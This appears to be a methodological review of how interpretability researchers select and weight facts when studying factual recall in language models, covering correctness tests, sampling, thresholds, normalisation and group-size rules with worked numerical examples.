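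On questions about who wrote a book, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8B scored 0% in the generation test. In forced choice, no model scored below 50% on any relation, and Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that even the small models favour the correct answer. Guessing would also score about 50%, so a single result near that level is no evidence of knowledge. But if these models were only guessing, some of their scores should have fallen below 50%, which suggests that they have some information about the answers.

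Selecting facts by forced choice would count at least half of the book-author questions as known to models that never named an author. Tracing the probability of the correct author on those questions would probably produce tiny effects. Forced choice makes more sense when the experiment measures the same comparison, as in the study by Lu and colleagues, who selected and traced facts by the difference in logits between the correct answer and a foil. Even there, restoring the preference for the correct answer did not make the model give it, since repairing the Qwen3 expert they had singled out raised the correct answer's probability in 67.2% of cases but never made it the top token.

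*Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Any test based on generated answers would classify these facts as unknown to the model.

### Agreement across wordings

A correct answer may depend on the exact wording of the prompt, so some researchers require the same answer to several versions. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a user persuades a model to accept a false answer. To check that a model knew the true answer beforehand, they required correct answers to both the original question and an independent paraphrase. The eight models they ran locally met this requirement on between 22 (1.5%) and 313 (20.9%) of 1,500 questions. The models' small size and the strict grading contributed to these low rates, along with the second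 wording.

Saynova and colleagues used agreement across wordings of the same query to measure confidence separately from correctness. They called a prediction confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and a guess if it appeared for only one. They chose these thresholds by inspecting examples. The confidence threshold was stricter for relations with fewer wordings. A confident answer had to appear for all five wordings for place of birth, but only five of 16 for country of origin.

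Wording can change a model's answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a false capital in the prompt, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time in a question-and-answer format and 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of". The false statement probably made the answers less stable than they would be for an ordinary factual question, but a single wording is still a weak test of what a model can recall.

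Keeping only facts for which the model gives the same answer across reworded prompts excludes those it can retrieve only through one familiar phrase. It also keeps consistent guesses based on cues that remain after rewording, such as a national-sounding name. Agreement between templates as similar as "was created in" and "created in" adds little evidence that the model knows the fact.

### Repeated sampling

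Researchers can also keep the same wording of a question, draw several answers at random from the model's probabilities, and count how many are correct. Aijaz and colleagues drew eight answers per question. They called a fact known if at least 75% were correct, weak if at least 25% were correct, and unknown otherwise.

The categories vary between studies even when their names are alike. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses 32 samples and requires 85% correct for "highly known". *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) varies the worked examples placed before the question and requires a correct answer every time. Applying each study's cut-offs to the same success rates gives different labels:

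| Share correct | Aijaz and colleagues | *When to Trust Context* | *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Known | Highly known | Highly known |
| 75% | Known | Maybe known | Maybe known |
| 12.5% | Unknown | Weakly known | Maybe known |
| 0% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Sampling several answers to each question gives a graded measure and reduces the influence of a single lucky answer. However, evaluators need to check the answers for correctness as well as consistency. In an example from *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), a model gives the same wrong answer all five times, which the paper labels "confident unknown". The paper also has a category for facts that a model gets right when it always picks the most probable token but wrong when it samples.

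When Aijaz and colleagues drew new answers from Gemma-4-12B for 5,004 facts, 98.9% of the facts labeled unknown and 93.3% of those labeled known kept their labels, but only 59.6% of those labeled weak did. Borderline facts can therefore enter or leave a sample by chance.

The number of samples a study needs depends on its purpose. Across the five models, a single answer was enough to identify unknown facts with a precision of 91% to 97%. Separating known from weak facts was harder. Among facts that were not unknown, labels from one answer matched the eight-answer labels 57% to 79% of the time, and labels from four answers matched them 88% to 94% of the time. Sampling on this scale also takes a lot of compute, and the study's experiments took about 9,950 GPU-hours in total.

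Aijaz and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate known from unknown facts using a model's hidden states before it generated any text. The classifier scored 0.89 to 0.95 across three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using it to select facts for a causal study would be risky, because selecting facts by their hidden states could shape what researchers then find in those states.

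### How a probability threshold raises a raw effect

A probability threshold can increase the measured effect of an intervention even if the model retrieves every fact in the same way, because the total effect cannot exceed the clean probability.

Suppose corrupting the subject lowers one answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and another's from 0.2 to 0.067. The total effects are 0.6 and about 0.133, so the first is 4.5 times the second, although both answers lose two thirds of their probability. If a study contains equal numbers of both kinds of fact, the average total effect is about 0.37. A confidence cut-off of 0.5 removes the second kind and raises the average to 0.6.

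The same arithmetic applies to larger samples. Write F for the proportional fall, so that TE = P(clean) × F. If F is unrelated to the clean probability, then:

average TE = average P(clean) × average F

If corruption removes a fixed share of the clean probability, a threshold that doubles the average clean probability also doubles the average total effect. In the GPT-2 XL experiment by Meng and colleagues, corruption removed 69% of the average probability, for a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The facts that Park and Jo traced in LLaMA-3-8B started at an average probability of 71%. If corruption removed 69% of that too, the total effect would be about 49 percentage points, even with no difference in mechanism.

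The indirect effect is not limited as strictly, because repairing a state could push the probability above its clean value. Usually, though, a repair recovers part of the probability that the corruption removed. If it recovers half for both invented facts above, the indirect effects are 0.3 and 0.067, which differ by the same factor of 4.5.

Probability is also nonlinear in the logits, so a modest rise in logit difference can appear as a jump in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda show this happening around layer 17 in an experiment on GPT-2 medium, and they generally prefer measures based on logits. The choice of measure can change where an effect appears to be. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL after adding noise, their measure of the relative weight of the last subject token was 1.74 using probability and 0.77 using logit difference.

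Even with logits, whether the effects on the two invented facts count as equal depends on the comparison the researchers care about. The log-odds, which compare an answer's probability with that of all other answers combined, fall by about 3.0 for the first fact and 1.2 for the second. If each answer is instead compared with a single foil whose probability stays fixed, the log of the probability ratio falls by the same amount for both facts, about 1.1.

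### Normalising the effect

Dividing by the total effect removes the advantage of a high starting probability, so a repair that recovers half the loss scores 50% whether the loss was 60 or 13 percentage points. Hase and colleagues used this fraction in 2023, and Saynova and colleagues adapted it.

Dividing by a small total effect makes the normalised result unstable. An error of one percentage point in the indirect effect changes the normalised result by 1.7 points if the total effect is 60 points, by 7.5 points if it is 13.3, and by 100 points if it is 1. Low-probability facts always have small total effects, so they produce many of the extreme values.

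Researchers deal with this in several ways, and each changes the result:

- **Capping.** Saynova and colleagues limit each normalised effect to between −1 and 1. This stops one fact from dominating, but a fact that gains 0.2 percentage points after losing 0.1 still counts as a full recovery. They also divide by the absolute size of the total effect, because corruption raised the answer's probability for 22 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts.
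- **Dropping.** Park and Jo left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compared models at matched confidence. This avoids the worst ratios by adding another selection rule.
- **Replacing zeros.** *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sets the denominator to 1 whenever it is zero. The calculation then runs, but for those prompts it returns a raw difference in logits, which does not belong on the same scale as the other scores.
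- **Dividing the averages.** *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the average gain from an intervention by the average gain from a reference intervention. The denominator was positive every time the study resampled its prompts.

Dividing the averages is the most stable of these methods, but it brings back some of the weighting that normalisation was supposed to remove. Writing NIE for the normalised indirect effect, and leaving out facts with a total effect of zero:

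average IE / average TE = average(TE × NIE) / average TE

This is a weighted average that gives more weight to facts with larger total effects. Suppose a repair recovers 50% of the loss on the fact that fell by 60 points and 20% on the fact that fell by 13.3 points. Averaging the two percentages gives 35%, while dividing the average effects gives about 45%. The difference equals Cov(TE, NIE) divided by the average TE, the same form as the selection gap. A raw average therefore acts like a soft selection rule that keeps every fact but favors those with large total effects.

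Normalising does not correct for the facts that a threshold has already removed, and the normalised effect can rise with confidence. Park and Jo divided each model's retained facts into thirds by clean probability. In all four models, the peak normalised effect was higher in the top third than in the bottom third (85.9% against 72.6% for LLaMA-3-8B, and 31.0% against 17.7% for LLaDA-8B), though in three of the models the middle third had the lowest peak. The peak stayed at the last subject token in the early to middle layers.

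They also report the peak for bands of clean probability ten percentage points wide. Averaging these figures, weighted by the number of facts in each band, gives a rough estimate of what a 50% cut-off would do:

| Model | Facts at 10% or above | Share at 50% or above | Peak, all these facts | Peak, 50% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 835 | 76% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 676 | 45% | 75% | 76% |
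| LLaDA-8B | 548 | 58% | 24% | 30% |
| Dream-7B | 621 | 45% | 39% | 48% |

The cut-off would barely change the result for LLaMA and Qwen, which generate text from left to right. It would add about five points for LLaDA and eight for Dream, which fill in masked words. These estimates are approximate because the peaks in different bands may fall at slightly different layers. Even so, they suggest that the same threshold can affect models quite differently, both before and after normalisation.

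### High-probability and low-probability prompts

Saynova and colleagues compare most directly the prompts that models complete with high probability and those they complete with low probability. For their main tracing results, they used the predictions with the highest probabilities. They then repeated the analysis on 1,000 low-probability predictions, split roughly equally among answers that the model had probably recalled, answers based on surface cues, and guesses.

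In both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the low-probability prompts gave larger effects at the last token of the prompt. The ceiling on raw effects cannot explain this, since it would make effects on low-probability prompts smaller. This suggests that a study restricted to high-probability answers may understate the role of the last token.

Saynova and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Their test of confidence, agreement across wordings, may not have separated confident answers from guesses well enough, or models may process high- and low-probability cases differently. Their experiment doesn't show which is correct, and they describe the differences only as qualitative.

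Their comparison of raw and normalised averages used 1,000 predictions of the same three kinds. The raw average peaked strongly in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, mostly because of the recalled facts. Normalising weighted the predictions more equally and weakened that peak. A reader who saw only the raw average might conclude that the whole sample depends on this site, although about two thirds of the predictions were surface-cue answers or guesses.

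Saynova and colleagues suggest that a difference between raw and normalised results can reveal a mixed dataset. This check is easy to run, but the covariance formula shows that any correlation between the total effect and the normalised effect will produce a difference. That correlation could come from a mixture of mechanisms, one mechanism that works better on facts the model is confident about, or capped ratios at low probabilities. A difference is a reason to look at the groups separately, but it does not identify the cause.

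### Comparing models on separate or shared facts

The same rule usually selects different facts for different models, so a difference between two models' averages can come from the models, the facts or both. Lu and colleagues selected facts separately for Qwen3 and Mixtral, and the mix of relations differed. People's native languages, for example, made up 16 of the 256 cases for Qwen3 and 26 for Mixtral. Lu and colleagues therefore present the results as two case studies instead of a controlled comparison.

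Using only the facts that both models know removes this difference, but the remaining sample leans towards easy facts. An invented pool of 1,000 facts shows how the choice can change the conclusion. The last two columns give the normalised effect of repairing one layer in each model.

| Facts | Number | Effect in model A | Effect in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known by both | 200 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Known by A only | 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
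| Known by B only | 300 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Known by neither | 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With separate samples, model A averages (200 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.5) / 300, or about 0.57, and model B averages (200 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.5) / 500, or 0.54, so the layer appears to matter slightly more in A. On the 200 shared facts, both models average 0.6, so the layer appears to matter equally in both. Over all 1,000 facts, A averages 0.34 and B averages 0.38, so the layer matters more in B.

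The averages from the separate samples describe how each model behaves on facts it knows. The shared sample compares the models on identical facts, but it contains only a fifth of the pool. Researchers could also use the 600 facts that at least one model knows, on which A averages about 0.43 and B averages 0.5. This also compares the models on identical facts, but it includes some that one model gets wrong, where the effect is harder to interpret.

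Dutta and colleagues report both kinds of comparison for three sizes of Qwen 3.5. They measured how often a model adopted a false answer under pressure from a user. On separate samples, the 2B model did so on 89.7% of 97 questions, the 4B model on 82.6% of 241, and the 9B model on 55.4% of 287. The gap between the 2B and 9B models was 34.3 percentage points on these samples and 44.9 points on the 78 questions that all three models had passed.

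In this case, separate samples understated the difference between the models. The 2B model's rate was close to its maximum, so most of the change probably came from the 9B model, which seems to have resisted pressure better on questions that even the smallest model could answer. The 78 shared questions were 80% of those the 2B model had passed but only 27% of those the 9B model had passed, so they represent the small model's knowledge much better than the large model's.

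Shared samples can become very small when the models come from different families. For pairs of models, Aijaz and colleagues divided the number of facts counted as known for both models by the number counted as known for at least one. This overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.61 for models from different families, compared with 0.87 when they tested the same model twice. The overlap between unknown facts was higher, at 0.75 to 0.91. The tested facts were mostly obscure, and the overlap between known facts might be higher for popular subjects.

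In the Arabic results, the overlap between the facts that different models knew was 5 to 12 times as large as chance would produce, so some facts are easier for all the models. Adding models to a comparison therefore tends to leave fewer and easier facts.

Park and Jo compared models within bands of clean probability instead of on the same facts. Across the bands, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% of LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Differences in confidence therefore do not explain the masked models' weaker peaks. But the facts within a band still differed between models, and so did the number of facts. LLaMA had 283 facts at 90% or above, while LLaDA had 56. Matching on probability leaves open whether the models would differ as much on the same facts.

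## Setting a minimum number of facts per group

After filtering facts by correctness or confidence, many researchers group the remaining ones and drop any group with too few left. The groups are usually relations, because the facts in a relation share a template and call for the same kind of answer. Researchers can also group facts by answer, such as all the landmarks whose correct answer is "France", or by type of subject, such as people or companies. Grouping can show that a method works for one kind of fact and fails for another, which a single average would hide.

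An average over very few facts is unstable. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) excludes relations with fewer than five test facts for this reason. With five facts, each answer changes accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Researchers also need enough facts to fit a method on some and test it on the rest. Chanin and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's hidden states that represents a concept such as "located in France". They used some subjects with that answer to find the direction and kept others to test it. They excluded relations in which every answer belongs to a single subject, such as countries' capitals, because those relations leave no second subject for testing. This rule, in effect a minimum number of facts per answer, cut the factual relations in their dataset from 26 to 21.

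Experiments that swap information between prompts need pairs of facts. In one test, Hernandez and colleagues altered a model's internal representation of Miles Davis so that the model would name Cat Stevens's instrument, the guitar, instead of the trumpet. This requires two facts from the same relation with different answers, so five facts give at most 10 usable pairs, and 20 give at most 190.

A large group can still be a poor source of pairs. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers are Antarctica, so fewer than half of randomly chosen pairs have different answers. The relation has 947 facts, so it would have met a minimum size requirement.

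### How a minimum compounds a correctness test

A minimum group size applied after a correctness test removes more of the facts from groups that the model finds hard. Suppose a group starts with n facts and the model passes each one with probability a, independently of the others. The group survives a minimum of m facts with probability:

P(survival) = P(Binomial(n, a) ≥ m)

In an example with 40 facts per group, a group is kept only if the model passes at least 10 of them. If the pass rate is 0.5, the model passes 20 facts on average, and the probability of keeping the group is above 0.99. If the pass rate is 0.2, the model passes eight on average, and the probability is about 0.27.

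A hypothetical pool with equal numbers of these strong and weak groups shows the combined effect of the two rules. A dropped group counts as zero facts in the averages.

| Stage | Facts per strong group | Facts per weak group | Share of facts from strong groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| After the correctness test | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| After the minimum of 10 | 20 | 3 | 87% |

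If the effect under study is larger in strong groups, the minimum therefore widens a selection gap that the correctness test has already opened.

The weak groups that survive are also partly lucky. They average 11.2 correct answers out of 40, so their pass rate looks like 28% when it is really 20%. Some of the luck may come from the test itself, such as correct guesses, and repeating the test would then tend to bring the number back towards eight. Some may also come from the dataset, if the 40 facts happen to be easier than most facts of their kind.

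Whether a relation meets the minimum can depend on which examples are in the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues put eight worked examples before each question and repeated the test with 24 random sets of examples. GPT-2 XL correctly named an average of 15.4 company chief executives, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A minimum of 15 correct answers would have kept this relation in some trials and dropped it in others.

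Passes are rarely independent, because one awkward template can make a model fail on a whole relation. In the extreme case, where all 40 facts in a group pass or fail together, the group's chance of being kept equals its pass rate, which is 0.5 for the strong groups and 0.2 for the weak ones.

### Counting facts before or after the test

Researchers can apply the minimum to all the facts in a group or only to those the model answers correctly. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to all the facts. They used Hernandez and colleagues' dataset to look for neurons in Llama 2 that respond to a particular relation. They first kept the 12 relations with more than 300 facts, then removed the facts the model got wrong from the prompts they used to find the neurons. Chanin and colleagues removed wrong answers first, then applied their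 minimum of five.

A minimum number of facts per group can exclude many more groups when it is applied after removing the facts the model answered incorrectly. In the counts that Hernandez and colleagues published, 12 factual relations have more than 300 facts, but GPT-J answered more than 300 correctly in only five. For example, the dataset has 994 facts about people's mothers, of which GPT-J answered about 183 correctly.

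Counting the facts in each relation before testing gives every model the same relations, so Liu and colleagues could compare the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 on the same 12. However, a relation may then have too few correct answers. Counting only correct answers after the test prevents this, but which relations are included then depends on what the model knows.

Liu and colleagues also set aside 50 random facts per relation before removing the facts the model got wrong, and used them to measure the effect of switching the neurons off. This test set therefore included facts the model did not know. But an accuracy based on 50 facts has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, even in a relation with 900 facts.

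### What a minimum of 100 would have hidden

Hernandez and colleagues published enough detail about each relation to show what a stricter minimum would have done to their results. They approximated part of the model's computation with a linear formula:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state at an intermediate layer, and o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts its answer. Hernandez and colleagues estimated the matrix W and the vector b by averaging local approximations from eight facts, and β corrects for W being too small. They then measured faithfulness, which is how often the formula and the full model give the same first token for other facts in the relation.

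In GPT-J, a model from 2021, faithfulness for factual relations ranged from 6% for company chief executives to 92% for countries' largest cities. No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% on chief executives, although GPT-J named many of them correctly (69 according to the main text, about 90 on average according to the appendix). They concluded that the model produces these answers through a more complicated, non-linear process.

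When they plotted faithfulness against the success of their swaps, Hernandez and colleagues used bold points for relations with at least 30 test facts but left the smaller relations in the plot. According to the appendix, 15 of the 26 factual relations reach 30 correct answers. A minimum of 100 would have left 12:

| GPT-J, factual relations | All 26 | At least 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 26 | 12 |
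| Correct facts | 4,652 | 4,287 |
| Lowest faithfulness | 6% (chief executives) | 7% (people's fathers) |
| Highest faithfulness | 92% (largest cities) | 76% (athletes' sports) |
| Average over relations | 48% | 41% |
| Average over correct facts | 45% | 45% |

The minimum would have removed more than half of the relations but kept 92% of the correct facts. The relation for chief executives would have been removed, but those for people's fathers (7%) and mothers (14%) would have remained, so the finding that the formula fails for some relations would still have held.

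The larger loss would have been among the relations the formula fits best. Countries' capitals, languages and largest cities all have a faithfulness of 88% or more, and a minimum of 100 would have removed all three because the dataset has only 24 facts for each. Eight of those served as worked examples, and GPT-J answered nearly all of the other 16 correctly. A minimum group size can therefore exclude a relation either because the model knows little about it or because the dataset contains few facts about it.

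The same minimum would select different relations for another model. GPT-2 XL would keep 10 of the 12, losing people's mothers and occupations.

### Later studies with weaker minimums

Later work suggests that researchers do not always need a minimum number of correct answers to fit this kind of formula. Merullo and colleagues fitted it on eight facts per relation, whether or not the model answered them correctly. This let them use the same facts for different models and for earlier versions of the same model.

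To check this choice, they used OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, to compare formulas fitted only on correct answers, only on wrong answers, and on an equal mix of both. They found no notable difference on average. However, they had to omit cases in which OLMo-7B gave too few wrong answers. This effectively sets a minimum number of wrong answers, which removes the easiest relations instead of the hardest, so the check provides little evidence about relations the model knows almost completely.

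Rohweder and colleagues did not need a correctness test and set no minimum group size. Their 28 relations contain between 19 and 994 facts each, and they marked the scores of five relations with fewer than ten test facts as coarse. In OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness was 5% for company chief executives and 7% for both fathers and mothers. So low scores like those Hernandez and colleagues found in GPT-J also occur in another model, and without limiting the facts to those the model answers correctly.

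Some of the high scores for small relations may come from how Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β. For each relation, they picked the best of 36 combinations using the same facts that they then scored. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and scores are noisier in small groups.

Researchers can also add facts to a small group, but the new facts may differ from the old ones. In one experiment, Rohweder and colleagues combined parts of the formula for capital cities with parts of the formula for largest cities. They needed countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model knew both answers. The dataset contained nine, so they tested 22 more countries and added the 13 that met both conditions. The ordinary formula reproduced the capital for 7 of the 9 original countries (78%) but only 5 of the 13 new ones, which are mentioned less often in text,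 so the success rate for the enlarged group was 55%.

The correctness test also affected this experiment. For each of the nine countries that failed, the model gave the same city as both the capital and the largest city. The test therefore removed exactly the countries for which the model did not distinguish between the two relations.

### A minimum amount of evidence for each fact

A minimum can also apply to individual facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. They trained small GPT-2-type models on two datasets: a 5.6-billion-token sample of Common Corpus (openly licensed and public-domain text) and a 4.8-billion-token copy of English Wikipedia. They tested the models on BEAR, a set of 7,731 multiple-choice facts, and counted a fact as learned only if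 the model ranked the correct answer first under all three of the fact's templates.

They restricted the main analysis to facts whose two entities appeared together at least 10 times in the training text, because they expected the model to have too little evidence to plausibly learn facts with fewer mentions. This left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

| Share of facts learned | Model trained on Common Corpus | Model trained on Wikipedia | Original GPT-2 small | Original GPT-2 medium |
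|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,731 facts | 3.6% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| 601 facts supported by Common Corpus | 18.8% | – | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| 3,221 facts supported by Wikipedia | – | 20.5% | 11.6% | 18.3% |

The two new models scored 18.8% and 20.5% on the facts supported by their own training text, but over all the facts, the Wikipedia model learned nearly four times as many as the other. The scores are close partly because the smaller set, the Common Corpus facts, is much easier. Both original GPT-2 models scored more than twice as high on it as on the Wikipedia facts.

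The percentages also imply that the models learned many facts below the minimum. These make up roughly 165 of the 278 or so facts the Common Corpus model learned, and about 376 of the 1,036 the Wikipedia model learned. The Wikipedia model's success rate was about 8% below the minimum, compared with 20.5% above it. A model is therefore more likely to learn facts with at least ten mentions, but many facts with fewer counted mentions still pass the test. The model may have learned from related facts, favoured a common answer, or seen mentions that the name matching missed.

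Sindlinger and colleagues then retrained each model without the sentences that supported the facts, and kept only the facts that the full model had learned and the retrained model had not. This left 52 facts for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia in their analysis of influence functions.

A minimum amount of evidence per fact applies to each fact separately, unlike a minimum number of facts per group. A fact with 15 supporting mentions passes the evidence rule regardless of the other facts in its relation. With a minimum of ten known facts per relation, the same fact would be excluded if the model knew only eight others. The evidence rule also doesn't guarantee a stable average for each relation, because it may leave one relation with 200 facts and another with two.

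Evidence can also be averaged over a group. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo-7B consistently formed a good linear approximation for a relation once its subjects and objects appeared together about 1,000 times on average. Some facts in such a relation could still have very little evidence, since a few common pairs can raise the average.

### Averaging over facts or over groups

Once researchers have chosen their groups, they can give equal weight to each fact or to each group. Let n be the number of facts in a group and Y the group's average result. The two averages differ by:

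fact average − group average = Cov(n, Y) / average n

The covariance is taken across groups. The fact average is higher than the group average if larger groups have higher results, and lower if larger groups have lower results.

A third of GPT-J's correct factual answers come from just two relations, landmarks' continents and people's native languages, so these two strongly influence the average over facts. Chanin and colleagues therefore scored each relation separately and averaged the scores, to stop relations with more test facts from dominating.

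The fact average describes a typical fact in the dataset, while the group average describes a typical relation. Both involve arbitrary choices. The number of facts in a relation often depends on how the researchers collected them, and the list of relations depends on how they divided the subject matter. For instance, this dataset treats people's fathers and mothers as two relations. Combining them into one would roughly halve their weight in the group average and leave the fact average unchanged.

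A minimum group size usually changes the group average more than the fact average, because the group average weights all groups equally, however small. In the GPT-J results, a minimum of 100 facts lowers the group average by about seven points and barely changes the fact average. The group average is higher than the fact average when all 26 relations are included, but lower when only 12 remain.

Dropping small groups can make the average across groups less precise. If the relations are treated as a random sample of all possible relations, the standard error of GPT-J's average faithfulness is about 4.7 points with all 26 relations and 6.0 points with the 12 largest. The minimum removes the noisiest scores, but it also removes more than half of the relations, and scores vary widely between relations.

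### Keeping small groups in the analysis

Researchers can keep a small group in the results and report an interval that reflects its size. For countries' capitals, GPT-J's faithfulness of 88% corresponds to about 14 of 16 facts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 97%. For company chief executives, 6% of about 90 facts gives an interval of roughly 2% to 12%. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the number of facts, but they are far enough apart to show that the formula fits capitals much better than chief executives. Sixteen facts are too few to establish whether it fits capitals better than it fits largest cities.

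Partial pooling is another way to keep small groups. It estimates each group's result by combining the group's own average with the average over all groups:

estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

In this formula, τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages, σ is the standard deviation of results within a group, and n is the number of facts in the group. The weight w approaches 1 as n grows, so the estimate for a large group stays close to that group's own average, while the estimate for a small group moves towards the overall average.

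Suppose the overall average is 40%, τ is 10 points and σ is 20 points. A group of five facts with an average of 70% gets a weight of 0.56 and an estimate of about 57%. A group of 100 facts with the same average gets a weight of 0.96 and an estimate of about 69%.

Partial pooling adjusts estimates less when the groups truly differ a lot. The true spread in faithfulness across GPT-J's factual relations is probably about 22 points. At that spread, partial pooling would lower the estimate for capitals only from 88% to about 83%, which is still higher than the estimate for any relation with at least 100 facts.

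Partial pooling assumes that small groups resemble the others apart from random variation. This may be wrong after a correctness test, since some groups are small because the model knows few of their facts. Researchers can relax the assumption by letting the expected result vary with the group's pass rate, or they can repeat the analysis with several minimums. Neither step recovers the facts that the correctness test removed. If the model got every fact in a relation wrong, n is zero, and the simple formula above would assign that relation the overall average.

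## Which facts the rules leave out

Researchers rarely list the facts they excluded, but their selection rules give a good idea of which kinds are missing. A correctness test tends to remove facts about obscure subjects, and some facts fail it only because of the wording or language of the prompt. A format limit removes answers that don't fit the format, whether or not the model knows them.

### Rare subjects

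Language models are worse at recalling facts that appeared rarely in their training text, so correctness and confidence tests remove more of these facts. Researchers usually cannot count how often a fact appeared, so they use Wikipedia page views instead, a measure that comes from the PopQA dataset (2023). *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) used direct counts and found that, within individual languages, a model was more likely to recall facts that occurred more often in its training text. In Russian, it recalled almost every fact that occurred more than 1,000 times.

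*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured how recall depends on topic frequency and model size. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service scored each reference after checking its title, authors, year, venue and identifier, and a language model scored its relevance. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

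The main analysis used 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The fitted formula was:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the fitted values), S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula explains about 60% of the variance across 384 combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.599). Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. According to the fit, multiplying the number of parameters by 10 improves recall about as much as multiplying the number of works on the topic by 1,600.

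The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B were also more highly cited than those from the 405B version, with a median of 2,419 citations compared with 806. If the same holds for other facts, a correctness test selects fewer facts for a small model than for a large one, and the facts it selects are more famous.

The study covers only English-language references, and it uses the number of works on a topic as an indirect measure of how often the topic appears in training data. The models also chose which references to give. Smith and colleagues note that this probably favours easy, well-known works, so the scores are not pass rates for a fixed list of facts. The design is correlational, so it cannot establish that frequency causes better recall.

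### Facts a model stores but does not produce

A model can fail a correctness test because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but did not recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

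To test whether a model had stored (or "encoded") a fact, it was given the Wikipedia text up to the answer and either continued the text or answered a direct question that followed it. To test recall, the model answered four questions without the text. Two asked for the bassist and two asked for the band. In each pair, one question was worded much like Wikipedia and the other was conversational. The model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

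A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test, and as recalled if it passed all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues asked the recall questions with and without "thinking", in which a model produces reasoning before it answers. They ran the storage tests without thinking, so that the model could not work out an answer it had not stored.

The results for the 13 models, as percentages of the gradable facts, were:

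| Model | Not stored | Stored, not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 18.1 | 13.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 26.9 | 19.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 43.5 |
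| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.9 | 28.1 | 14.6 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The small remainder in each row consists of facts that failed the storage tests but that the model answered with thinking.

A correctness test excludes a different mix of stored and unstored facts for each model. If researchers kept only the facts a model recalls directly, they would exclude about 28% of facts for Gemini 3 Pro, nearly all of which the model has stored. They would exclude 64% for Gemma 3 27B, which has stored a little under two thirds of them, and 99% for Gemma 3 1B, which has not stored most of them. Excluding stored facts doesn't harm a study of successful recall, but a study of how models store facts would lose some of the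 facts it is meant to cover.

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a test of direct recall would keep about 84% of popular facts and 60% of rare ones.

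For 10 of the 13 models, popularity made a substantially larger difference to recall than to storage. The exceptions were Gemma 3 at 12B, 4B and 1B, which are closer in size to the models that causal researchers usually study. When the rules exclude a rare fact, a small model is more likely than a large one not to have stored it at all.

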